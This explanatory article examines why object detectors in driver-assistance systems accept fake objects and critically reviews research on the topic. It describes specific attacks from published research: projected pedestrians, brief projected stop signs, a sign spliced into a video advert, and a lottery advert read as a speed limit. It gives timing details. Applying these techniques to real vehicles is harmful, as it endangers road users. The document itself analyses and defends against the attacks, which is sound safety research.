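# Why object detectors accept implausible objects

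## Object detectors and what makes an object implausible

An object detector is a trained model that finds objects in camera images, draws a box around each one and gives the box a class name and a score. It can detect a picture of an object as if the object were really there. In one test on a closed road, a Tesla Model X braked for an image of a pedestrian that researchers had projected onto the asphalt.

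Detectors of this kind are used in driver-assistance systems (camera-based equipment that warns, brakes or steers), surveillance cameras and robots. The usual explanation for such mistakes is that a detector matches learned patterns without checking whether the object could really be there. To judge that explanation, we need to know something about how a detector gets from a camera image to a bounding box, and we need a stricter definition of "implausible" than the everyday one.

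### From pixels to boxes

An object detector receives an image as a grid of numbers. A grey image has one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white, as Birchfield (2026) explains in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. None of these numbers records how far away a surface was, what it was made of, or whether it emitted light.

The grid then passes through a stack of layers. Each unit in the first layer takes a small patch of pixels, multiplies every value by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum on if it exceeds zero. With suitable weights, the sum is large where the patch contains a pattern such as a vertical edge, and small elsewhere. A pattern the network has learned to respond to in this way is called a feature. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so an edge produces the same response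 anywhere in the picture. The next layer does the same arithmetic on the output of the first and can respond to corners. Later layers can respond to wheels, faces or whole outlines.

The grid also gets coarser in higher layers. *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) adapted a network whose last grid has one position every 16 pixels. Most pedestrians in the older Caltech benchmark are about 80 pixels tall and 40 wide, so a person covers about five positions by two and a half. Halving the spacing to 8 pixels helped the detector with small figures.

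Each unit in the later layers of the network depends on a wide region of the original image, called its receptive field. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) point out in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* that Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector from 2015, takes the features for every box from the last layer, whatever the size of the box. The receptive fields behind those features can be much larger than the object, or smaller. A unit that contributes to the score for a pedestrian may therefore also respond to the pavement and a bus shelter.

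Many detectors start from a large set of preset boxes, called anchors, which vary in size and proportion and cover the whole image. For each anchor, the network computes a correction to the box and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each class. A score of 0.93 for "person" means that the features in and around the box are similar, by the network's learned measure, to those of boxes that people labelled "person" in the training data. It does not measure the probability that a person is there. The program discards every box that scores below a threshold, such as 0.5.

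The detector is usually left with several boxes around the same object. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the boxes of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. It measures overlap by intersection over union, which is the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. For example, two boxes of 40 by 80 pixels, one shifted sideways by 10 pixels, share 2,400 pixels and together cover 4,000, so their intersection over union is 0.6. With a limit of 0.5, the lower-scoring box is deleted. This is the last step, so a plausibility check, which tests whether the object could really be where the box is, would be an additional one.

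A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first sorts the anchors into foreground and background, then classifies and adjusts the promising ones. One-stage detectors, such as SSD and the YOLO family, save time by skipping the sorting and computing boxes and classes in a single pass. Most convolutional detectors of either kind still need the suppression step, according to *Towards Unbiased Source-Free Object Detection via Vision Foundation Models* (2026). DETR, published in 2020, brought the transformer to object detection. A transformer is a network built on attention, a calculation that weighs features from all parts of the image against each other. DETR has a fixed number of learned vectors, called "object queries", and turns each into either one box with one class or "no object". In training, according to *Where, How, and When* (2026), each labelled object is paired with exactly one output,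 so the network learns not to produce duplicates and no longer needs the suppression step. DETR was slow to train. According to *DFIR-DETR* (2025), a successor called RT-DETR made the approach fast enough for live video.

### Training, and two kinds of error

To train a detector, people first draw boxes around objects in thousands of images and name each object. Braun and colleagues' dataset, for example, has more than 238,200 people labelled by hand in about 47,300 street images from 31 European cities. The network predicts its own boxes for an image, and a formula called the loss measures how far they are from the labelled boxes as a single number. An optimiser then shifts every weight in the network slightly in the direction that lowers this number. After many passes over the images, the network responds to whatever patterns best separate the labelled boxes from everything else.

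In training, boxes that overlap a labelled person well serve as positive examples, and boxes elsewhere serve as negatives, or background. Because background is so plentiful, SSD and some other detectors train only on the hardest negatives, the patches of background with the largest error. A poster of a person would make an excellent hard negative if the annotators left it in the background. For CityPersons, however, Zhang and colleagues asked annotators to search each image for people on posters, statues, mannequins and reflections and to mark these areas "ignore", and the training procedure takes no negatives from such areas. Excluding doubtful regions had some practical justification, since keeping crowds and unclear areas out of the negatives lowered the miss rate on the Caltech images from 12.70 to 11.37 per cent.

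A false positive is a detection where there is no such object, and a false negative is a real object that the detector misses. To count them, an evaluator matches the detector's boxes with the labelled ones, commonly requiring an overlap of at least 0.5. Two ratios then summarise the result, and *COTONET* (2026), a paper on finding cotton bolls in fields, gives the standard forms:

- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)
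- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

If a street holds 100 pedestrians and a detector draws 95 boxes, 90 of them correct, its precision is about 95 per cent and its recall is 90 per cent. Raising the score threshold removes false positives but adds false negatives. The right threshold depends on whether a human driver is also watching the road. In 2018 Braun and colleagues wrote that about 90 per cent correct detection was acceptable for driver assistance if there were almost no false alarms, because the driver could still notice what the system missed; a car without a driver needs far better detection.

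Whether a detection is a false positive also depends on the labels. Under the CityPersons rules, a box on a poster does not count as a mistake. *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for following people through video, likewise neither rewards nor penalises detections of reflections, drawings, photographs, dolls and mannequins. Other training sets contain labelling errors. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey of road datasets, found one in which figures on posters and reflections on cars were labelled as a distant group of people. A detector can therefore earn an excellent published score even if it draws a box around every poster in the street.

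### Five relations between an object and its scene

Before any of these networks existed, Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) studied what makes an object fit its surroundings. In *Scene Perception*, they proposed that five relations are enough to tell a well-formed scene from a display of unrelated objects, and illustrated each relation with a fire hydrant.

| Relation | What normally holds | A hydrant that breaks it |
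|---|---|---|
| Support | Objects rest on a surface | It floats in the air |
| Interposition | An opaque object hides what is behind it | The building behind it passes through it |
| Probability | Objects occur in some kinds of scene and not in others | It is in a kitchen |
| Position | An object that belongs in a scene has its usual places there | It sits on top of a mailbox in the street |
| Familiar size | Objects have a limited range of sizes relative to each other | It is larger than a building |

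A detected object is implausible if a real object of the labeled class at the box's location would break at least one of these relations.

The definition depends heavily on the class name. An observer can tell that something is floating, or fails to hide its background, without knowing what it is, but can judge its probability, position and size only after identifying it. Whether an object needs support also depends on its class, since birds and balloons need no surface under them. Size means size relative to neighbouring objects, after allowing for distance. In an example from Biederman and colleagues, a kitchen chair drawn at a fixed size looks larger than a refrigerator when moved to the background of the drawing and smaller than a cup when moved to the foreground. Violations also vary in degree (two judges rated them on a ten-point scale), and in some places, such as junkyards and some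 shop windows, objects routinely break the relations.

People register these violations very quickly. In the first of two experiments, 96 students saw line drawings of scenes for 150 milliseconds each, too short for a second eye movement, and said whether a named object had been at a marked spot. They missed 24.9 per cent of the objects in normal settings and 45.0 per cent of those that broke a relation. Wrong size impaired detection most, reducing sensitivity from 1.70 to 0.61 on a scale where zero means guessing, while interposition violations did not impair it. In the second experiment, 48 people judged whether an object broke any of the relations. After the same brief glimpse, they caught 88 per cent of the violations and wrongly reported violations for 10.3 per cent of the normal objects. Interposition was again the exception, as they missed many more of these violations than of the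 other kinds.

These were simple drawings, but *When Pigs Fly* (2021) reports an effect in the same direction for objects suspended in mid-air, shown alongside things they don't usually appear with, or enlarged two to four times. The result for enlarged objects is striking because larger objects are ordinarily easier to recognise. In human vision, the setting affects whether people recognise an object, and people can also separately judge that the object doesn't fit.

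The five relations concern how well-formed objects are arranged and leave their features aside. Biederman and colleagues turned down the most popular candidate for a sixth relation, the upside-down object, on exactly this ground: turning an object over changes the features by which people know it. For the same reason a hydrant that is perfectly flat, or that glows, or that vanishes after half a second, breaks none of the five. Catching a fake takes a second set of properties, which belong to the physical thing in front of the camera:

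- Colour: a stop sign may have the wrong red, or a projected figure may take on the tint of the road beneath it.
- Surface: a picture shows the texture of whatever carries it, such as brick, asphalt or the seams of a bus panel.
- Light: a solid object reflects the light that falls on it and casts a shadow, while a screen gives off light of its own.
- Depth: a real pedestrian stands nearer than the wall behind, and a picture of one lies in the wall.
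- Persistence: real objects do not appear from nowhere and disappear a moment later.

Whether an object is implausible is independent of whether it is fake. A life-sized poster at a bus stop can show a person of the right height, in a likely place, with both feet at ground level. The figure fits its surroundings, but no person is there. Real scenes can also look physically impossible, which leads viewers to mistake them for artificial ones. This is common enough that *Beyond What Meets the Eye* (2026), a study of illusions in everyday photographs, gives such scenes their own category.

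### Depictions, phantoms, optimised patterns and misplaced objects

Four cases are easy to confuse. They differ in whether an object of the named class is present and whether a person looking at the same spot would use the same name.

A depiction is any picture of an object, such as a poster, print, screen image or projection. The object itself is absent, but a person would still name it and add that it is a picture. Google's Open Images dataset labels depictions in a similar way. According to its documentation, *Subset with Bounding Boxes (600 classes), Object Segmentations, Visual Relationships*, a cartoon or drawing of an object gets a box with the ordinary class name and an "IsDepiction" flag, which marks things that are not real physical instances.

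A phantom is a depiction without depth that somebody uses to make a driving system react as if the object were there. Passengers printed on the side of a bus are just a depiction, even if a car brakes for them, but the same image would be a phantom if someone had put it there to make cars brake. An optimised pattern is an image computed to trigger or suppress a detection. A person may see only coloured noise in it and no object, so such patterns are useful evidence of which features a detector matches.

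Finally, when a real object appears in an unusual place, the detector is right to draw the box, and the risk is a false negative, where it misses the object. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025) lists out-of-context objects among the field's standing difficulties, along with blur, bad weather and objects that hide one another.

Some objects, such as mannequins, are hard to place in these categories. A mannequin is not strictly a depiction, because it is not a picture. It has depth, casts a shadow, hides what is behind it and stays where it is, and in a shop window it breaks none of the five relations. The label "person" is still false, and no test of surface, light or depth will correct it. Even so, it is reasonable for a car to brake for a mannequin lying in its lane.

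When a detector finds a person in a mirror, the person is real but is somewhere else. A pair of cameras measuring distance would place the figure behind the glass, perhaps inside a solid wall, instead of finding a flat picture. Discarding all reflections would lose useful information, since drivers rely on mirrors at blind junctions to see what is coming.

A stop sign carried on a lorry is a real sign with the right colours, solid and lasting. It breaks the position relation, because stop signs belong on posts at the roadside, but "stop sign" is still the correct output. If the car behind the lorry stops, the fault is in a later part of the driving system, which treats every stop sign as an order to its own car. A stop sign painted on the lorry's rear doors would be a depiction, but the consequence for the driver would be the same.

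A cow standing on a living room carpet at its normal size violates only the probability relation. The detector's box is correct, and a plausibility check that deleted it would turn a true positive into a false negative. A cow on the television in the same room is a depiction, and its box should be removed, at least if the detector is meant to report what is physically present. The flatness of the screen and the light coming from it distinguish the two cases. The type of room does not, because a live cow is equally improbable in both.

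## Projected, displayed and printed fakes that driving systems accepted

Researchers have fooled driving systems with fakes on closed roads, and drivers have seen similar mistakes in ordinary traffic. Most of the experiments come from one group at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested two commercial driver-assistance systems with fakes, some shown for less than a second. One, in the Tesla Model X, can steer and brake the car under the driver's supervision. The other, the Mobileye 630, is a windscreen camera with a small display that owners can add to an ordinary car. It warns the driver but can't control the car.

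A speed limit on the Mobileye display therefore shows that the device detected a sign, but not how a car would respond. A Tesla shows both, because its dashboard displays what the system has detected and the car then brakes or keeps going. The group also ran some detectors on photographs and recordings with no car attached. Those tests produce boxes and scores, but a driving system takes several more steps between drawing a box and braking.

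### A pedestrian projected on the road

For the pedestrian test, the group closed a road, with permission from the local authorities, and projected a picture of a person onto it. They drove a Model X with HW 2.5, a version of Tesla's on-board hardware, towards the picture with the cruise control set to 18 miles per hour (29 km/h). The system detected the picture as a pedestrian, showed it on the dashboard and braked, slowing the car to 14 miles per hour (23 km/h).

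The car slowed by 4 miles per hour, well short of an emergency stop. The group describe a single run, which they also filmed, and don't say how many they attempted. They mention no comparison run with a plain patch of light on the asphalt, which would have shown whether the car brakes for any bright shape ahead. Glare is an unlikely cause, because the dashboard displayed a pedestrian. We don't know how often the car would brake for such a picture, including at other speeds or on other roads.

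The picture broke interposition most clearly of the five relations, since the grain and markings of the road stay visible through projected light. It hardly broke the relation of probability, because pedestrians do appear on roads. The picture also lay flat on the road. The Model X braked even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors had nothing solid to detect there. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues suggest on the project's website, *Phantom of the ADAS*, that this may be because Tesla prefers to err on the side of caution. The website also shows a projected car that a Tesla with HW 2.5 detected as a real one.

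The group thought a remote attacker might project the figure from a drone. They did not test this because local rules forbid drones near roads. It is unclear whether the image from a hovering projector would be steady and sharp enough.

The group measured how often road-sign detectors accept projected signs when the detectors run outside a car. They drove past signs projected onto nine different surfaces, recorded them with a dashboard camera and gave the images to seven detectors. Depending on the detector, between 81.2 and 99.7 per cent of the fakes passed as signs. The selection of images probably inflated these rates, because the group had first run one strong detector over the recordings and kept only crops of the signs it found. The numbers come from the evaluation of GhostBusters, the group's own plausibility check, and the selection suits that purpose because such a check is used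 only after a detection.

### How long a fake sign has to last

A real stop sign appears far ahead, grows as the car approaches and then leaves the camera's view. A projected sign can be much briefer, and the group wanted to find the shortest projection that the Tesla would still treat as a sign.

Researchers set up a white screen 2 metres in front of a Model X and projected stop signs onto it. Their projector showed 24 frames a second, so the shortest time a sign could appear was one frame, or about 41 milliseconds. They made 24 videos. In the first, the sign appeared for one frame in every second, in frame 1 of the first second, frame 2 of the next, and so on for 24 seconds. The second video showed 23 signs, each lasting two frames. Each later video made the sign one frame longer, until the last showed one sign for a full second. Because the sign shifted by a frame each time, it appeared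 at every possible point within the second, as it might on a real road.

For each video, the group divided the number of detections by the number of appearances. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames. The group attributes this to the car's need to respond to road signs quickly and accurately.

The experiment has the fewest trials where its result is strongest. A sign of *n* frames appears 25 − *n* times, so the video with one-frame signs contains 24 appearances, the one with eleven-frame signs contains 14, and the one with 24-frame signs contains only one. If each video ran once, 14 detections out of 14 are compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 81 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. All the videos above ten frames together contain 105 appearances, which would raise that lower limit to about 97 per cent. Even this is generous,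 because the calculation treats the appearances as independent, although they shared one car, one screen and one distance.

In this set-up, detection became reliable when signs were shown for more than 416 milliseconds, though signs shown for less time could sometimes succeed. The test measured only detection, because a screen 2 metres ahead leaves no room to drive and brake.

The sign broke the relations of support and position as well as persistence, since it had no post and appeared on a white sheet directly in the car's path. Its flatness is weaker evidence of a fake than the pedestrian's, because a real stop sign is also flat. A real sign differs in depth from its picture mainly because the scenery behind it is further away.

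### A stop sign inside an advertisement

In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues added a stop sign to the upper left corner of a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube for nine consecutive frames, which they give as 500 milliseconds. They played the result on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road, powered by a second car. The television stood in for a digital billboard because they did not want to hack into a real one. A Model X with the newer HW 3 approached using Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and speed control. The stop sign appeared on the dashboard and the car stopped in the middle of the road.

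However, the car may have stopped because the television was in the middle of the road. The paper doesn't report the obvious control, a second run with the same television showing the original advertisement. The dashboard showed a stop sign, which again supports the group's explanation but doesn't settle how much the obstacle contributed. Putting the screen at the roadside, where billboards usually stand, would have removed the doubt.

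The fake sign broke several of the rules. It appeared in a moving picture, gave off its own light and vanished after half a second. It was also too small. A 42-inch widescreen television is about 52 centimetres high, which is shorter than an ordinary stop sign, and the fake filled only a corner of the screen. In a camera image, though, a small sign may look like a full-sized one further away, so its size alone might not have exposed it.

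The group describe such signs as hard to perceive but report no test with human viewers. Half a second is more than three times as long as the glimpse that Biederman and colleagues gave their viewers, who still caught most violations. A driver could well see the sign if they happened to look at the screen, but might miss it while watching the road. The group's phrase "a few milliseconds" is also an understatement, because their projector could not show an image for less than 41 milliseconds.

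Different accounts of the work give different durations, and it is easy to mix them up.

| Duration | Set-up | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 416 ms | Tesla Model X, projector and white screen 2 m away | The car detected every sign that lasted longer |
| 500 ms | Tesla Model X with HW 3, television on a campus road | Length of the sign in the run in which the car stopped |
| 125 ms | Tesla and billboard advertisement on the project website; Mobileye in a news report | Uncertain |

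The project website by Nassi and colleagues opens by claiming that a stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds made the Tesla stop. Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), an item on a security news site, gives the durations as 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and an eighth of a second (125 milliseconds, or three projector frames) for the Mobileye device. The most likely explanation is that the website mistakenly gives the Mobileye figure for the Tesla. A Tesla might still occasionally detect a sign shown for 125 milliseconds, but the only Tesla experiment described used the longer duration. The 500-millisecond figure may also be rounded, because nine frames in half a second means 18 frames a second, an unusual speed for video. At 24 frames a second, nine frames would last 375 milliseconds.

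The website also reports that the Mobileye device gave false notifications for projected signs and for signs in an advertisement on a screen. The only direct effect in these cases is a wrong symbol on a display, and any further effect depends on whether the driver believes it.

The group kept Tesla and Mobileye informed by email from early May to 19 October. Tesla has since adopted newer hardware, and it updates the software of existing cars remotely, so a car from the tests may well respond differently today. The tests showed what these systems accepted at the time, but they did not measure how often cars now on sale accept such fakes.

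### Signs in the wrong colour and on the wrong surface

*bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) lists several other attacks that had worked on commercial systems by altering real signs and roads. Small changes to printed signs fooled a system made by Harman, stickers made a Tesla steer towards oncoming traffic, and Comma.ai's system mistook dirt on a road for a lane marking. Nassi, Shams and colleagues used ordinary pictures of signs to test which properties a sign must have for the Mobileye 630 PRO to recognise it.

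This device has a camera below the rear-view mirror and a display in front of the driver. It warns when the car drifts out of its lane, follows another vehicle too closely or is about to hit something, and it reads traffic signs. Its pedestrian warning works only in daylight and, in the standard setting, below 50 km/h. Sunlight washes out a projection, which may be why the group tested the device with signs and used the Tesla for the projected pedestrian.

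In the first experiment, a projector displayed traffic signs on a white screen on a closed road, and a Renault Captur with the Mobileye device drove straight towards the screen at about 25 km/h. The group first checked that the device detected the signs in their true colours, then repeated the test in colours that real traffic signs do not have. The device accepted all of them. A research detector, a version of Faster R-CNN, also accepted a sign that consisted only of slightly altered grey on a grey background.

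Nassi and colleagues conclude that the device classifies a sign by its shape and ignores colour. Their evidence shows only that the device did not reject a sign for any of the wrong colours they tried. They do not give the number of signs, colours or runs. They also report no tests of signs with the right colours and the wrong shape, which the device should reject if it relies on shape alone. The device may also use colour in some conditions and not in others. Giving colour little weight would be sensible, since paint fades and street lamps tint everything beneath them.

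In the second experiment, the group projected traffic signs onto the leaves of a tree from 2.5 metres away and drove the same car towards the tree at the same speed. The device again reported the projections as real signs. Nassi and colleagues take this as proof that the device ignores a sign's surroundings.

A tree is a rather weak test of context, though, because plenty of real signs stand in front of trees, so foliage around a sign is no reason to reject it. The projected sign looked wrong because it had the texture of leaves, with gaps and shadows running through it, and lacked the smooth plate and post of a real sign. The experiment therefore shows more about surface and support than about context. A clean test of context would have to put the same realistic sign first at the roadside and then somewhere signs never occur, and change nothing else. The white screen in the colour experiment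 came closer to this, as traffic signs do not normally face the driver from a sheet across the road, but it had the same flaw, since the sign was a projection in both conditions.

### A lottery number read as a speed limit

In their third experiment, Nassi and colleagues used a printed lottery advertisement with a row of winning numbers that looked much like speed limits. They changed the middle number from 35 to 30 because the Mobileye device does not recognise a limit of 35 km/h. They attached the advertisement to the back of a car, as a stand-in for the back of a bus, and followed it around a closed car park in the Renault. The device displayed a speed limit of 30 km/h.

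In a second scenario, it displayed a limit of 50 km/h. The group attribute this to another number in the row, a 50 that was part of the original advertisement. Since that number had not been changed, the result suggests that an ordinary advertisement can produce a false speed limit by chance.

The paper again doesn't report the number of runs. It also doesn't report how far behind the advertisement the Renault was, or for how much of the drive the display showed the false limit. A comparison with the unaltered advertisement would also have been useful to see whether the device read a 50 from it as readily.

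Nassi and colleagues also describe cars that slow down and cause a traffic jam, or speed up beyond the real limit. These are predictions about other systems, because the Mobileye 630 PRO cannot change a car's speed and the Renault's driver was free to ignore the display. A false sign would change a car's speed only if the car's software sent the reading to the speed control without comparing it with a map or the last sign the car passed.

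The Renault's system mainly failed to account for position. The speed limit it read was moving ahead of the car at the car's own speed, much like a stop sign carried on a lorry. Checking how long the number stayed in view would not have caught the error, because it remained visible for as long as the Renault followed. The neighbouring numbers should also have raised doubt, since no road has a row of different speed limits.

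A simple rule to ignore signs on vehicles would cause its own problems. Lorries in several European countries carry round stickers showing their own maximum speed, but a vehicle at roadworks may carry a sign that applies to the traffic behind it.

### Mistakes that nobody planned

Some of the best-known cases involved no attacker. Nassi and colleagues describe two from press articles published in 2020 and 2021. In one, a Tesla mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and slowed to a stop. In the other, a Tesla mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light and tried to slow down.

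In these cases, unlike in most of the experiments, both the false detection and the response happened without anyone staging them. But they are single incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so we cannot infer from them how often the same cars handled restaurant signs and the moon correctly.

Both objects are real, not depictions. The Burger King sign is solid and permanent and reflects light as a sign should, so it would have passed tests of depth or surface. The system misclassified it, and the clues to the mistake were its lettering and position, since a restaurant sign usually stands on private ground and well above the height of a stop sign.

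The moon broke the relations of support and position, since a traffic light hangs from something and is usually at a junction. But in a single image, the yellow disc is the right size for a lamp a little way down the road. The moon covers about half a degree of the view, as does a traffic-light lamp 30 centimetres wide at a distance of 34 metres. The difference in size appears only as the car moves. After another 17 metres, a real lamp would look twice as wide, while the moon would look the same size.

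Detectors run on their own, without a car, also mistake printed people for real ones. Nassi and colleagues show one detector that boxed the figures on a billboard as pedestrians and another that boxed a person in a bus advertisement as a pedestrian. Like the selected images in their other studies, these two pictures show that the error happens, but not how often.

### The bus advertisement in London

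Early in 2026, several news outlets reported that a driverless car had made an emergency stop because it mistook the actors in a printed, life-size advertisement on the side of a bus for pedestrians in the road. The advertisement was for *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.*, a film from 2015.

The story comes from John McDermid, professor of software engineering at the University of York. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* repeats his comment from the British press that the picture was an advertisement, "but to an AI, it was human beings". The article paraphrases him as saying that the car braked hard. Its headline names Waymo, the American robotaxi company, but according to the article itself, McDermid did not name Waymo or say when the incident took place.

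Other reports add detail but no evidence. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians*, which relies on *The Telegraph*, states that the emergency braking system activated and that nobody reported injuries. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which relies on the *Express*, places the event on a London street and attributes the explanation to researchers at York. Neither report identifies the vehicle, its operator or the date.

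McDermid made the remark at the Science Media Centre in London, which arranges briefings by scientists for journalists. The centre's announcement of a robotaxi briefing, *Driverless taxis coming to London*, lists him as a speaker and includes incidents in earlier trials among the topics, but doesn't mention a bus. All the reports therefore trace back to one spoken remark, with no video, vehicle log or operator statement to support it.

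The date of the film is also puzzling. Film advertisements normally run around the time of release, and Guessing Headlights points out that the Waymo name dates only from December 2016. If a car did meet this bus in 2015, it was probably an experimental vehicle, and its behaviour would tell us little about the robotaxis of 2026. Somebody may instead have run a detector on recorded street images, with the braking added to the story later. McDermid's quoted words would fit that version equally well.

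The false detection is easy to believe, given what detectors have done with other bus advertisements. The emergency stop remains unconfirmed.

If the incident happened as reported, the system failed to use depth and surface cues to reject the actors pictured on the bus. The figures fitted their surroundings, as a life-sized poster at a bus stop would. If the bus was moving, another clue was that they moved with it in a fixed pose.

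The effect of such a mistake depends on where the bus is. Nassi and colleagues observe that when the bus is directly ahead, it makes little difference whether a system detects the printed person or the bus, because the car should slow down or stop for either. The mistake matters more when the bus is in the next lane, because a car can safely pass a bus there but has good reason to brake for a group of people who seem to be standing at the edge of its own lane.

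## The argument that detectors match features and were never taught to spot fakes

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues trace these mistakes to the way people train detectors. Detectors, in their phrase, are "essentially feature matchers". Training gives them a driver's skill at finding pedestrians and signs, but not the judgement with which a driver dismisses a fake one. The explanation has three premises:

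1. A detector reports an object when the image contains the features it has learned for that class.
2. A depiction has those features, because it reproduces the object's geometry, edges, outline and colours.
3. The training images included no projections that annotators had labelled as fakes.

The detector therefore accepts the depiction as the object. This argument explains only the detector's output, not why a Model X braked when its radar had nothing solid to detect. The braking depended on how Tesla combined its sensors.

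### Which premises rest on observation

Every detector matches features in a weak sense, because a network computes its scores only from features. But some features can reveal a fake, such as the grain of asphalt showing through a projected figure or the frame of a poster. A network that had learned to respond to these could match features and still reject fakes. The argument therefore needs the stronger claim that detectors learn the features of objects but few or none that distinguish a picture from the real thing.

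Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues infer this stronger claim from two examples: a Faster R-CNN detector that drew boxes around people in advertisements, and the Tesla that detected a projected pedestrian. The claim is supposed to explain these same mistakes, so they are poor evidence for it. Experiments that change one property of an object at a time, or measurements inside the network, would provide better evidence.

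*PHANTOM* (2025) tested distorted pictures on the road surface that look like solid vehicles from one viewpoint. The detector YOLOv5's internal responses to one of these pictures were highly similar to its responses to an ordinary image. Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a score, mainly highlighted the wheels and rear edges of the pictured vehicle. The researchers conclude that the pictures work because they preserve the patterns that the network associates with real vehicles.

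This result supports the premise that depictions share an object's features, at least for one detector and one kind of picture. It doesn't show that the network couldn't distinguish the picture from the vehicle. The researchers also plotted the difference between the two sets of responses, and a later layer could in principle learn to use any remaining difference.

The same pictures fooled a range of other detectors. *PHANTOM* attributes this to the detectors sharing a way of extracting features, but shared training data would explain it just as well, since many research detectors start from weights trained on COCO, a large public collection of labelled everyday photographs.

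Colour is an odd item in the list of shared features, and the argument works equally well without it. In their later work on advertisements, Nassi and colleagues conclude that detectors do not use a sign's colour. If they are right, a fake gains nothing from having the correct colour.

The premise about training images is an inference for Tesla and Mobileye, the cases that matter most, because neither company publishes its training data. Both had probably collected few images of projected pedestrians by 2020. But any camera driven through a city records plenty of posters, and somebody has to decide how to label the people they show.

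### A worked example of the loss

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 patches that look like people. Of these, 9,900 show real people and 100 show pictures of people on posters and screens. Annotators labelled 80 of the pictures "person" and left the other 20 unlabelled, so training treats those 20 as background. These numbers are invented to illustrate what a detector can and can't learn from the loss.

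Cross-entropy is a common loss. For a patch with score *p*, it is −ln *p* if the label is "person" and −ln(1 − *p*) if the patch counts as background. A score of 0.998 therefore gives a loss of 0.002 on a patch labelled "person" and 6.2 on a patch of background.

To keep the example simple, assume that the patches all look equally like people. If the network has no feature that separates pictures from people, it has to give every patch the same score, and the total loss is

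L(*p*) = −9,980 ln *p* − 20 ln(1 − *p*).

The loss is lowest where 9,980/*p* = 20/(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.998. Each of the 20 unlabelled pictures pushes the score down strongly, but the other 9,980 patches each push it up slightly, and together they balance the 20. At that score, the average loss per patch is 0.0144.

Suppose the network learns a feature that responds to every picture and to no real person, such as the border of a poster. Real people can then score close to 1. The best score for the pictures is the share that annotators labelled "person", which is 0.8. The average loss per patch drops by 0.0094, to 0.0050.

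That is about two thirds of the loss in this simple example. But real training sets also contain tiny and half-hidden people, whom Braun and colleagues list among the major challenges for detectors on the Caltech images. If such cases kept the average loss at 0.1, the new feature would reduce it by less than a tenth.

The score of 0.8 matters more than the size of the saving. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector would still accept every picture. The network would be able to tell pictures from people, and its boxes would be the same as before. The result changes only if the labels change:

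| Treatment of the 100 pictures | Best score for all patches, without the feature | Best score for pictures, with the feature | Loss saved per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 labelled "person", 20 unlabelled | 0.998 | 0.8 | 0.009 |
| 20 labelled "person", 80 unlabelled | 0.992 | 0.2 | 0.042 |
| All unlabelled | 0.990 | 0 | 0.056 |
| All marked "ignore" | 1 | Any | 0 |

Pictures score below 0.5 only when annotators leave more than half of them unlabelled. CityPersons marks posters as "ignore" areas, which excludes them from the loss. Training therefore does not correct a poster's score, which depends on how the network generalises from real people.

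Some detectors, such as SSD, train on the hardest negatives, which would include all 20 unlabelled pictures, each with a loss of 6.2. This gives these pictures more weight than easy background such as sky, but 80 similar pictures still have the label "person".

A network may also have features that respond to pictures for some other reason. For example, COCO has a television class, so a detector trained on it learns what a screen looks like. But if annotators also labelled the people on the screen, the loss doesn't train the network to give them lower scores.

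Better labels seem to help a great deal with projected road signs. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues trained a single ordinary network on correctly labelled images of real and projected signs, and it caught 97.6 per cent of the projections without rejecting a real sign. The images therefore contained usable differences, but some of these may have been differences between the recordings, because the real signs and the projections came from separate drives.

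*PHANTOM* is less optimistic about retraining, arguing that no training set can cover every shape and viewing angle of such pictures. But a network doesn't need to train on every fake if it learns something that fakes have in common, such as the texture of the road. Experiments are needed to tell whether it learns that or memorises the examples.

### Labelling rules for pictures of people

A dataset's annotation rules determine whether it resembles the first row of the table or the last, and these rules differ widely. Ma, Ushiku and Sagara (2022), in *The Effect of Improving Annotation Quality on Object Detection Datasets*, drew up new rules for five classes in COCO and five in Google's Open Images. Their COCO rules include people on posters, on television and in mirrors, while their Open Images rules exclude people in posters, newspapers and mirrors. Both sets exclude statues, dolls, paintings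 and illustrations. A photograph of a man on the side of a bus therefore counts as a person under the COCO rules but as background under the Open Images rules.

These were the team's own rules for relabelling the images, and Ma and colleagues note that they did not write the two sets together. The original annotators may have followed different rules. Still, the rules show that careful people can reach opposite conclusions about the same poster.

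PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark, had a rule similar to COCO's. Its annotators labelled objects in pictures, posters and signs if the pictures were photorealistic, but not if they were cartoons or symbols. They also labelled objects in mirrors. This rule sorts things by whether they look real, so a detector trained under it learns to accept a good photograph of an object as the object.

Open Images records both an object's ordinary class name and an "IsDepiction" flag. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) reports that 5.45 per cent of the boxes in the training images have this flag, and that a bust counts as a depiction of a person. The dataset has about 15.4 million boxes, so roughly 800,000 must be flagged as depictions.

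The dataset therefore has many labelled depictions, but its annotation files store the flag in a separate column from the class name. A training program that reads only the class name and the box treats a cartoon dog as a dog. A developer who wanted a detector to reject depictions could use the flag to relabel them as background or as a separate class. Even then, because the photographs come from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, the training data would include many drawings and busts but presumably very few pedestrians projected onto asphalt.

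Datasets recorded from cars are harder to assess. Braun and colleagues count 218,505 pedestrians and 95,513 ignore regions in their European street images. They don't break down the ignore regions by cause, so we can't tell how many, if any, cover posters or reflections.

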